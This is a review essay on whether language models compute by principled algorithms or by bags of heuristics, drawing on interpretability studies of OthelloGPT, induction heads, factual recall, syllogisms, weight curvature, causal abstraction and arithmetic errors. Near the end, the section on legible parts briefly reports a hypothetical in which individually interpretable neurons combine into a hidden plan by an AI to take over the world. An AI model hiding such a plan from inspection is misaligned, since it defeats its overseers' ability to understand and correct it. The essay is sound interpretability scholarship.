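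Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested such descriptions more directly. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing the well-explained neurons with their trees' outputs left the model's predictions accurate, while removing these neurons made the predictions much less accurate.

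Singh and colleagues also chose two patterns for each square that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons for one of them. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, but in only 8% of the positions where the other pattern made it legal. The trees therefore identify the right neurons, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other components must support it too.

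One half of the computation is more principled than the other. All 1,036 patterns follow from one sentence in the rules of Othello, which requires a line of opposing discs to end in a disc of one's own. If the model's neurons cover all the patterns, they come close to a parallel algorithm, like the circuit for binary addition. By contrast, the model's rule for A4 doesn't follow from the rules of Othello, because it ignores colour, and it works only because other rules correct its mistakes.

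### Evidence of more order

Singh and colleagues point out that decision trees miss part of the mechanism. They cite Maar's 2025 analysis, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. These circuits are not rules about particular squares, so local rules give at best an incomplete account.

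The representation of the board also has some shared structure. A set of linear probes treats the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each square and state. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead gave each square *s* a vector *r*(*s*) and each state *c* (mine, theirs or empty) a vector *f*(*c*). The probe turns the model's activations into a matrix *B*, and scores the claim that square *s* has state *c* as

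*r*(*s*)ᵀ *B* *f*(*c*)

The vectors for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" are therefore the same for every square. This probe was 99% accurate with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes, and using it to edit the model's representation of the board changed the predicted moves almost perfectly. Most of the saving in parameters is possible simply because only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so two dimensions are always enough for them. The vectors for the squares are better evidence of structure, because they reflect the rows and columns of the board even though the model was given neither.

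Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. When trained on all the synthetic games, each model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. To compare how the models represented the game, they looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After mapping, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

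The comparison shows that different models arrive at similar representations, but this could be because they use the same heuristics. The models had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal moves in 27% to 38% of cases, so what the models had in common was not yet an accurate representation of the board.

### A board good enough for the next move

Other experiments found gaps in the world model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained Othello models further on small sets of these labels. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that relies on the board should give those sequences the same label. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 out of 1 on this test, while one with no Othello training scored 0.708. The Othello-trained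 model was also more likely than the other to give different boards the same label, especially if they allowed the same legal moves.

When Vafa and colleagues trained other models to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes that made no difference to the legal moves. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. Training directly rewards the model for representing a square that affects which moves are legal now. It rewards representing other squares only indirectly, because the model may need them for a later move or the same weights may already compute them at other points in the game. Rofin and colleagues estimated each of these influences during training and found that the total was clearly stronger for squares that mattered to the next move.

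Nanda and colleagues found attention heads in OthelloGPT that pick out one player's moves by attending to every second move. This works as long as the players alternate, but a player with no legal move must pass, and the list of moves doesn't mark passes. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, OthelloGPT's top prediction is legal 99.94% of the time overall and 98.67% after a pass. Errors are about twenty times as common after a pass as overall, as one would expect if part of the mechanism relies on alternation. They are still rare, so the model must have some way of compensating.

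The end of the game is another weak point. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the model may use simpler circuits at this stage, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. But altering the model's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it seems to use both the board and simpler circuits.

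Heuristics can thus produce a fairly coherent world model. If one changes a square on the network's internal Othello board, even to create an impossible position, the predicted moves change as the rules of the game require. Yet the network computes that board using many rules that are each incomplete and sometimes wrong. Finding a world model in a network is therefore weak evidence that the network computes it by a principled algorithm.

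Some game models do seem more neatly organised. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined a transformer trained on Sudoku, in which every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit once. The model organises its representation around these groups instead of individual cells, and separate components check each group's constraints. A small circuit handles the most common forced move, in which only one digit is still possible for a cell. Sudoku may suit a transformer better than Othello because placing a digit never changes the digits already on the grid.

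### Copying and line breaks

In models trained on ordinary text, the clearest example of a procedure that works regardless of content is the induction head, which continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text. If a story introduces someone called Quillon Vesk and "Quillon" appears again later, the induction head makes "Vesk" more likely as the next word, even if the name never occurred in the training data.

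It does so in two steps that must happen in order. At the first "Vesk", an attention head in an early layer attends to the previous token and records that it was "Quillon". At the second "Quillon", a head in a later layer attends to the position with this record and copies its token, "Vesk", to the output. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes the same circuit in a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of states. Much of the information in that transformer passed through an MLP, which an induction head doesn't strictly need, so even a simple procedure can have extra parts in a trained network.

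Rofin and colleagues provide evidence that such a circuit depends on both steps. The record that "Quillon" came before "Vesk" may not help predict the word after "Vesk", and becomes useful only later. When they blocked the part of the training signal that rewards storing information for later use, small transformers could not learn a task that requires a similar two-step circuit.

Induction heads do well on all five marks. They handle new tokens, the procedure can be described in two sentences, the same heads work in any kind of text, and the second step depends on the first. They should also make a characteristic mistake, which is to raise the probability of "Vesk" even when the second Quillon is a different person.

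Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a more elaborate mechanism to break lines. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies it in text with a maximum line width, as in many printed documents and code files. To decide whether to start a new line, the model has to compare the length of the next word with the space left. If lines hold 50 characters and the current one already has 44, "cat" fits but "aluminium" doesn't. The model can't work out the space left just by counting tokens, because tokens vary in length.

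Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve in a low-dimensional space, and represents the maximum line width on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two positions align when a particular number of characters remain. Several heads do this for different distances, and together they estimate the remaining space well. The model then represents this space and the length of the next word along different directions, which makes it easy to separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

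This procedure works for any words and for many line widths, and its steps have a clear order. It resembles the circles and helices that other models use for addition. Like them, it sums approximate contributions, since no single head measures the remaining space precisely. When the researchers inserted the symbols "@@", which have a special role in files that record changes to code, some of the heads attended to them and the model's line breaks became less reliable. This suggests that although the geometry is general, what the heads attend to depends partly on patterns learned from the training data.

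### Facts and syllogisms

Factual recall looks much more like a bag of heuristics. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examines prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads respond to the subject and promote things associated with the Colosseum, including Rome and Italy. Others respond to the kind of fact requested and promote many countries, whatever the subject. A third group responds to both, and the MLPs mostly promote answers of the requested kind. The model answers "Italy" because all of these sources promote it, just as the two-rule machine answers 85 for 47 + 38 because both rules support it.

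None of these contributions has to come first, and each can favour wrong answers. A strong association with the subject could make a model answer "Rome" when the question asks for a country. But it would be unfair to expect a compact rule here, because no principle implies that the Colosseum is in Italy. Any system has to store this association. A model can, however, reuse the method of combining a subject with a type of question, and the additive mechanism does this for many facts.

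Logic is a better test, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on its subject matter. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) studied syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the right continuation is C. An induction head would copy B, because B followed "all A are" the first time. They found that GPT-2 does favour B at first. Other attention heads then suppress B, the term the two premises share, and C becomes the model's top prediction.

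This circuit works with both letters and ordinary nouns, so it is largely independent of content. It is less clear whether it follows logical rules. The premises "All A are B" and "All C are B" don't settle whether all A are C, but a mechanism that only suppressed the repeated term, B, would still produce C as the answer. Kim and colleagues also found that other heads, which carry general knowledge, interfere with the circuit when the terms are meaningful. They conclude that the model has learned a reasoning mechanism that transfers between subjects, but not abstract logical principles.

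*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured this interference in larger models. It used arguments whose validity conflicts with their plausibility, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers", where the conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Adding a suitable direction to the activations could make a model rely less on plausibility. A fixed adjustment did not help every model, but choosing the adjustment separately for each argument improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Formal validity and plausibility thus both influence the same forward pass, and the output depends on their relative strength.

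### Separating shared weights from specialised ones

Tracing circuits one at a time can't show how much a model relies on general mechanisms overall. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies parts of the weights by how widely the model uses them.

They measure curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. Suppose each of 1,000 memorised passages depends on its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. The average curvature along each of these directions is 100/1,000, or 0.1. If all the passages also share a direction along which each has a curvature of 2, the average there is 2. Averaging therefore makes a direction that matters a lot to only one passage look flat compared with one that matters moderately to all of them.

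Computing the curvature for every combination of weights in a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation known as K-FAC. For each weight matrix *W*, they recorded the activations *a* that enter it and the gradients *g* at its output, which indicate how the loss would respond to a change there. They did this over about 20 million tokens and computed the averages

*A* = mean of *a* *a*ᵀ and *G* = mean of *g* *g*ᵀ

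Each of these matrices has characteristic directions (eigenvectors), and each direction has a strength (its eigenvalue). Any pair of directions, *u* from *G* and *v* from *A*, defines one component of *W*, with size *u*ᵀ*W* *v*. The component's estimated curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.

The researchers applied this to the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, whose training data is public. In two of the three weight matrices in each MLP of layers 23 to 25, they kept enough of the highest-curvature components to make up 60% of the total and set the rest to zero. The edited model was somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rising from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on particular tasks varied greatly.

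| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit cut the share of memorised passages that the model could complete word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as the largest city in a country, fell little, while accuracy on a rarer kind, the chief executives of companies, fell by 78%. This suggests that models store common facts in more widely shared components than they do rare facts.

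In arithmetic, the damage could be very specific. In a word problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and correctly found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added these up to 220 instead of 260. In a logic problem, the edit instead corrected a mistake the original model had made.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall rely heavily on specialised directions, while logical reasoning uses more general mechanisms. This fits the bag of heuristics, but curvature measures how widely a model uses a component, not how principled it is. The 28 neurons that add numbers, months and hours in Llama-3.1-8B form a compact mechanism, yet most text contains nothing to add, so this method might well classify them as specialised. Merullo and colleagues accept that models may also contain delicate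 structure for arithmetic. The other tasks may also have been robust because the edit changed only MLPs and left all the attention heads intact. When the prompt supplies the source text or the premises, these heads can copy much of what the answer needs, as induction heads do.

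## Does the verdict depend on how the mechanism is described?

The verdict depends partly on how the mechanism is described. A mechanism can look like many rules of thumb when researchers examine its neurons one at a time, and like a single procedure when they examine how the neurons work together. This is true of the textbook circuit for binary addition, and it may be true of the heuristic neurons in Llama if they read their values off circles. But either kind of description can be wrong, so the choice between them is not just a matter of taste.

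### Two descriptions of one circuit

In "The secretaries near the cars have", the verb has to agree with "secretaries", not with "cars", the nearest noun. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces this agreement in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights, to a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. This circuit is nearly as necessary and sufficient for agreement as the full set of components studied, which has about 6,000 times as many neurons.

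One could describe the circuit as a procedure that registers whether the subject is singular or plural, moves that information to the position before the verb, and chooses the matching form. One could also describe it as a vote in which some neurons promote the correct verb forms, others seem to oppose them, and the total affects which form the model prefers. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The first omits the opposing neurons, and the second omits the route the information takes. Both also leave out the contributions of another attention head and of some neurons that respond to prepositions.

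*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that describing the same mechanism at different levels is normal in science. Biologists can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple event, or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so the best one can depend on what the researchers want to know.

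This doesn't make every higher-level description acceptable. "The model adds" only restates what Llama outputs for 47 + 38. Saying that the two-rule machine carries, just because its answers match those of the school method, would be equally empty. To be more than a new label, a higher-level description should be shorter than the list of parts it replaces. It should also identify something inside the model that researchers can change with predictable results, and it should correctly predict what the model does on inputs they didn't use to write it.

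The formula for the network that adds modulo 113 does well by these standards, since it could replace most of the network's neurons. The heuristics in Llama do fairly well on intervention and prediction, but listing them doesn't explain why the model has these rules and not others. A formula that generated the list would explain this.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers use causal abstraction to test a higher-level description of a network by intervention. They write down a simple causal model that specifies a few variables and how they depend on each other. They then propose which activations in the network correspond to each variable, and check whether changing those activations has the same effect as changing the variable in the causal model.

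Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds by carrying. The simple model has a variable for the carry, which is 1 for 47 + 38 and 0 for 21 + 14. If the simple model works on 47 + 38 but takes its carry from 21 + 14, it gives 75 instead of 85. The researchers then run the network on 47 + 38 and replace the activations that supposedly hold the carry with those from 21 + 14. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also answer 75. They repeat this for many pairs of sums and compute

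interchange intervention accuracy = (swaps after which both give the same answer) / (all swaps)

The test is demanding because random damage would rarely produce the wrong answer 75. It can also expose a mistaken hypothesis, since the swap would make the network answer 35 if the activations actually held the whole sum. Feucht and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they swapped starting months between prompts.

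Finding the right activations is the hard part. As Méloux, Portet and colleagues explain in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Distributed Alignment Search looks for them by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment also used to train networks. It can find a variable that the network spreads over many neurons. However, it searches for whatever mapping makes the hypothesis succeed, so a high score may partly reflect the effort put into the search.

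### Too many explanations that fit

Méloux and colleagues examined whether tests like these single out one explanation, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several procedures give this result. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true. Their intermediate steps differ, so one would expect a network to follow at most one of them.

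The researchers first searched for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They found 85 different parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest. Each part had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total. The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a combined 159 mappings to the network that scored 100% on interchange interventions.

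As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest interpretation didn't settle which one was correct. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. XOR has only four inputs, apart from a little noise the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Addition up to 99 has 10,000 inputs, and a swap can combine any two of them. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, which could reduce the ambiguity, but it is also vastly larger. Nobody can list all the candidate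 explanations for such a model to find out.

Having several good explanations of a network may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Deciding whether a network uses an algorithm or heuristics requires more than prediction and control, but it may not require a unique explanation. It would be enough if all the explanations that pass the tests were compact, even if they disagreed about the steps. The clock and the pizza, for example, are both short procedures and may be versions of the same one.

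*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) identifies a more basic problem, which is that causal abstraction becomes "vacuous" without any restriction on the mapping between the network and the algorithm. Most work assumes that a network stores each quantity along fixed directions in its activations, so a linear mapping is enough to find it. With non-linear mappings, the researchers reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Presumably such a network preserves enough information about the input for a flexible mapping to compute the intermediate steps itself, in which case the algorithm is in the mapping rather than the network.

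Restricting researchers to linear mappings avoids this, but they would then miss any information the model stores non-linearly, and it may well store some that way. This is the dilemma the title refers to. Sometimes needing a complicated mapping is a sign that researchers have chosen the wrong variables. OthelloGPT's board seemed to require a non-linear mapping until Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs. Such a simple solution may not always exist. At a minimum, it seems sensible to run the same search on an untrained network for comparison, and to include a complicated mapping when measuring the length of the explanation.

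With these precautions, experiments can still count against a higher-level description. Experiments by Juan and colleagues, for example, support the description "it represents numbers by rotation" for Llama3.1-8B but not for Gemma 4, although both models' activations form circles.

### A bag of heuristics as a complete theory

A 2024 essay on the online forum LessWrong counts any simple, local and interpretable function as a heuristic, and proposes that a neural network is just a bag of such heuristics. The author accepts that the same forward pass may have more than one good explanation of this kind. An explanation is good enough if its heuristics reproduce the model's behaviour, leave out nothing important, include nothing superfluous and make sense to people. The least ambitious goal is to explain individual forward passes this way, and the most ambitious is to list every heuristic in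 a model and explain how they all combine.

The author concedes that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable, because a large enough bag of heuristics can describe almost any system, but the claim that people will be able to understand the heuristics is falsifiable. One commenter objected that this claim doesn't follow from the definition, since a computer is hard to understand even though it is made of logic gates that are each easy to understand. The author replied that people probably wouldn't need to keep nearly as many parts in mind at once as they would with a computer, and that automated tools could help.

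The same commenter suggested ways to make the hypothesis testable, such as requiring that each heuristic depend on fewer than five heuristics below it and influence fewer than five above it, or that a model use each heuristic in fewer than five ways. The author wanted more evidence before committing to such limits.

Others objected that models may also search and plan. A program that searches for a good chess move lists the possible moves, works out the resulting positions and compares them. Each step can consist of simple local functions, so by the essay's definition, search is a bag of heuristics too. But search differs from a rule such as "move a threatened queen" because its choice depends on comparing future positions, and the definition misses this difference. Jenner and colleagues, who studied look-ahead in a chess network, treated that difference as the thing to explain.

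In a discussion of ciphers in the comments, the author and a commenter agreed on how GPT-4 behaves and ended up disagreeing mostly about what to call the mechanism. A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decodes small shifts better than large ones, as a procedure that sometimes makes a mistake at each step would. It is also unusually good at a shift of 13, by far the most common in online text. The commenter took the advantage for small shifts as evidence of an algorithm. The author answered that the model could have heuristics for moving a letter by one place and a limited ability to combine them, and then allowed that this might fit the commenter's definition of an algorithm.

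### Neurons or learned features

Any limit on how many heuristics can interact depends on what counts as one heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues used individual neurons as their units, while Lindsey and colleagues used features from a substitute model. Many researchers had turned to learned features because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in the same neurons. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time.

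The features depend partly on the researchers' choices. With different settings, one feature may split into several narrower ones, and Williams and colleagues point out that researchers have no principled way to decide which version is right. Someone who counted a model's heuristics by counting its features would therefore get different numbers with different settings.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with learned features on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. With an improved method for scoring importance, the researchers needed only about 200 neurons for nearly perfect faithfulness. Removing those neurons had nearly the same effect as removing everything. Circuits made of learned features were no smaller.

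Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons because researchers had measured them at the MLP's output, where each number mixes contributions from many neurons. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times as large as circuits built from the neurons' own activations. Both described the same model doing the same task, so the number of parts in a circuit is a poor measure of how compact the mechanism is, unless there is a good reason for choosing those parts.

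Arora and colleagues also studied the connections between the 1,000 most important neurons. They needed about 100,000 connections, roughly 100 per neuron, to reach a faithfulness of over 80%. This is far more than the commenter's proposed limit of five, even though the task is a simple rule of grammar. A better way of grouping the neurons might reduce the number. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

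They then turned to questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Claude with learned features. A model can reach "Austin" by first identifying Texas as the state and then retrieving its capital. The researchers found 257 important neurons in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had reported, including one for Texas and one for outputting the name of a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model output the capitals of other states. Steering changed the top answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model output the state instead of its capital.

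The interventions changed the answer as the two-step description predicts, which is good evidence for it. The steps are also less likely to be an artefact of the method because they appeared in two models and with two kinds of unit, although the researchers knew which groups to expect when they chose the 23 neurons. Yet the parts of this procedure look like heuristics, so an ordered procedure can evidently include loose associations. For example, one of the neurons in the group for saying "Austin" has the automatic description "words ending in 'un'", which has nothing to do with Texas.

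### Neurons with one main job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. A neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, was famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately and calls each a "neuron pole". He estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. He and his colleagues don't yet understand 2% to 4% of them.

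Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron adds related meanings as it develops. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last look unrelated without that history, and even with it, only a generous definition would count them as one job. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on such definitions and on whether weak activations count. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

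The number of neurons that count as interpretable depends partly on the standard used. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, in 2023, but now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The model did not change in those three years. The increase comes from better tools and a different idea of what counts as a meaning.

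A companion study provides firmer evidence because it tests descriptions by prediction. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations in every forward pass increased its loss by only 2.9%, so most of what a neuron does depends on its strongest responses. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would respond to a given text. The predictions were 95% accurate, but the model only had to distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text, which is fairly easy if the neuron responds to, say, mentions of Colorado. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activations token by token. The simulation reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

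*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to texts about the Gospel of John. It seems to have two unrelated functions if described by its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the token "John". In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to that fact. This matches the additive account of factual recall, in which many partial associations support the same answer.

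The labels also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that changing selected neurons steers a model about as well as methods that require extra training. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and was the first author of the study of addition modulo 113, found the work in Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Tigges and colleagues themselves say that some neurons are polysemantic.

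### Legible parts and the whole

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. In Hindustan Times's account, a neuron for pointed objects might take part in a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Neither label would reveal the plan, because the plan depends on the combination. The point about logic gates and computers is the same, and the 100,000 connections behind subject–verb agreement suggest that the problem is practical as well as theoretical.

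For the same reason, we can't tell whether a mechanism is principled from how easy its parts are to understand. The entries in a stored table of sums are as easy to understand as parts can be, but no rule connects them. In networks that add by rotation, each neuron is noisy and hard to understand on its own, yet one short formula describes all the neurons and the networks' answers are exact.

The label "ends in 8" would likewise be correct for a neuron in Llama whether the neuron implemented one of many separately learned rules or computed the final digit from circular representations of numbers. To tell which, researchers would have to find what the neuron's inputs share with those of the neurons for the other nine digits, and whether a single rule predicts all ten.

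## Do heuristic mechanisms fail on new problems, and do written steps help?

A heuristic should fail when the pattern it relies on stops holding, while an algorithm that follows the structure of a problem should keep working. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for 36 + 59 needs an estimate within 5 of the true sum. That is easy to get for two-digit numbers, but for ten-digit numbers it is nearly as hard as finding the exact answer. The school method still works for ten-digit numbers because it only needs more of the same single-digit steps.

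Such predictions are hard to test because a correct procedure also fails on long problems if each of its steps is slightly unreliable.

### Errors in long additions

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from 2025 on arithmetic with pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits, telling them to write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro without code, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

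One type of error is misalignment, in which the model adds digits from the wrong columns. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokens group digits in threes from the left, so a number of any other length ends in a shorter token. The school method of addition would not depend on this grouping, but a model could follow that method and still misread where the columns are.

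The other is the close carry error. The model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. If each borderline column goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a sum with *n* such columns comes out right with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.02, the model would get 74% of sums with 15 borderline columns right, and 55% of those with 30. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 borderline columns and counted how many of these columns each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often close to what the formula predicts, especially for Google's Gemma 3 27B, although several models did better than predicted on the last borderline column.

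Falling accuracy on longer sums is weak evidence against an algorithm, because a model that followed the school method but got 2% of borderline columns wrong would produce the same accuracy figures. Bie and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the models use error-prone strategies and have not found a reliable way to add.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why borderline columns are difficult. It examines Qwen3-4B, a small model with one token per digit, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so at each digit it needs to anticipate the carry from all the columns further right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry into the hundreds is the whole part of

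14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

which is 1. Wen and colleagues call this sum the carry potential, Φ. They propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and σ is the typical size of the error, the probability of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed value lies more than *x* standard deviations above its mean. The best fit to the model's errors was σ ≈ 0.05. With that value, the formula gives an error rate of 42% at Φ = 1.01, 2.3% at Φ = 1.10 and practically zero at Φ = 1.5. The curve explained about 80% of the variation in the real error rates, which peaked near whole numbers.

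Two further experiments support this account. Wen and colleagues pushed the model's final-layer activations along the direction that separates a lower carry from a higher one, and answers near a boundary flipped after smaller pushes than answers far from one. They also used probes to read the column sum and the carry potential from the activations. Computing each digit from these two readings gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so most of the errors came from the carry reading. The researchers acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that computes the carry.

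### Why the errors can look the same

Wen and colleagues describe a short rule that would be exact if the model could estimate Φ exactly. On their account, Qwen3-4B therefore runs something close to an algorithm on imprecise numbers. But a bag of range heuristics would produce almost the same pattern of errors. Suppose some neurons promote a carry of 0 when Φ is below 1, others promote a carry of 1 when Φ is between 1 and 2, and their activity changes gradually at the edges of these ranges. At Φ = 1.5 only the second group is active, and the carry is right. At Φ = 1.01 both groups are partly active and the model could output either carry, so the errors would again cluster at whole numbers.

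For the same reason, a noisy algorithm could still explain the failures that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, where the right heuristics were present but slightly too weak. Stronger evidence against an algorithm would be errors that depend on something the correct procedure ignores, such as how common a number is in text or how the tokens divide it. Among the addition results, GPT-5's bias toward lengths divisible by three comes closest to this.

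Multiplication errors in one small model look less like the result of noise in a carry. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 products. For Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit numbers, the carry-potential curve fit worse than a constant error rate. The model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave still had the correct parity (odd or even) in 92.7% of cases, compared with about 44% by chance.

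A carry that is off by one changes an even digit to an odd one, so misjudged carries can't explain most of these errors. They look more like the result of several partial rules, with those for size and parity succeeding and those for the exact digit failing. But the effect was much weaker in two related Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Even in Qwen3.5-2B, most errors in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns were off by one. Bolton and colleagues studied only the models' answers, so their explanation, which relies on internal representations, still needs to be tested by intervention.

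### A procedure that training doesn't find

A network may also fail because it never learned a procedure it could have carried out. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, written with the units digit first. It got about 81% of digits right but less than 1% of whole products. A twelve-layer model did no better.

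The network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one early, then the third-lowest, and never learned the four in between. Each digit depends on a running value. If *s*ₖ is the sum of all the digit products that belong in column *k*, and *r*ₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column before, then

*ĉ*ₖ = *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁

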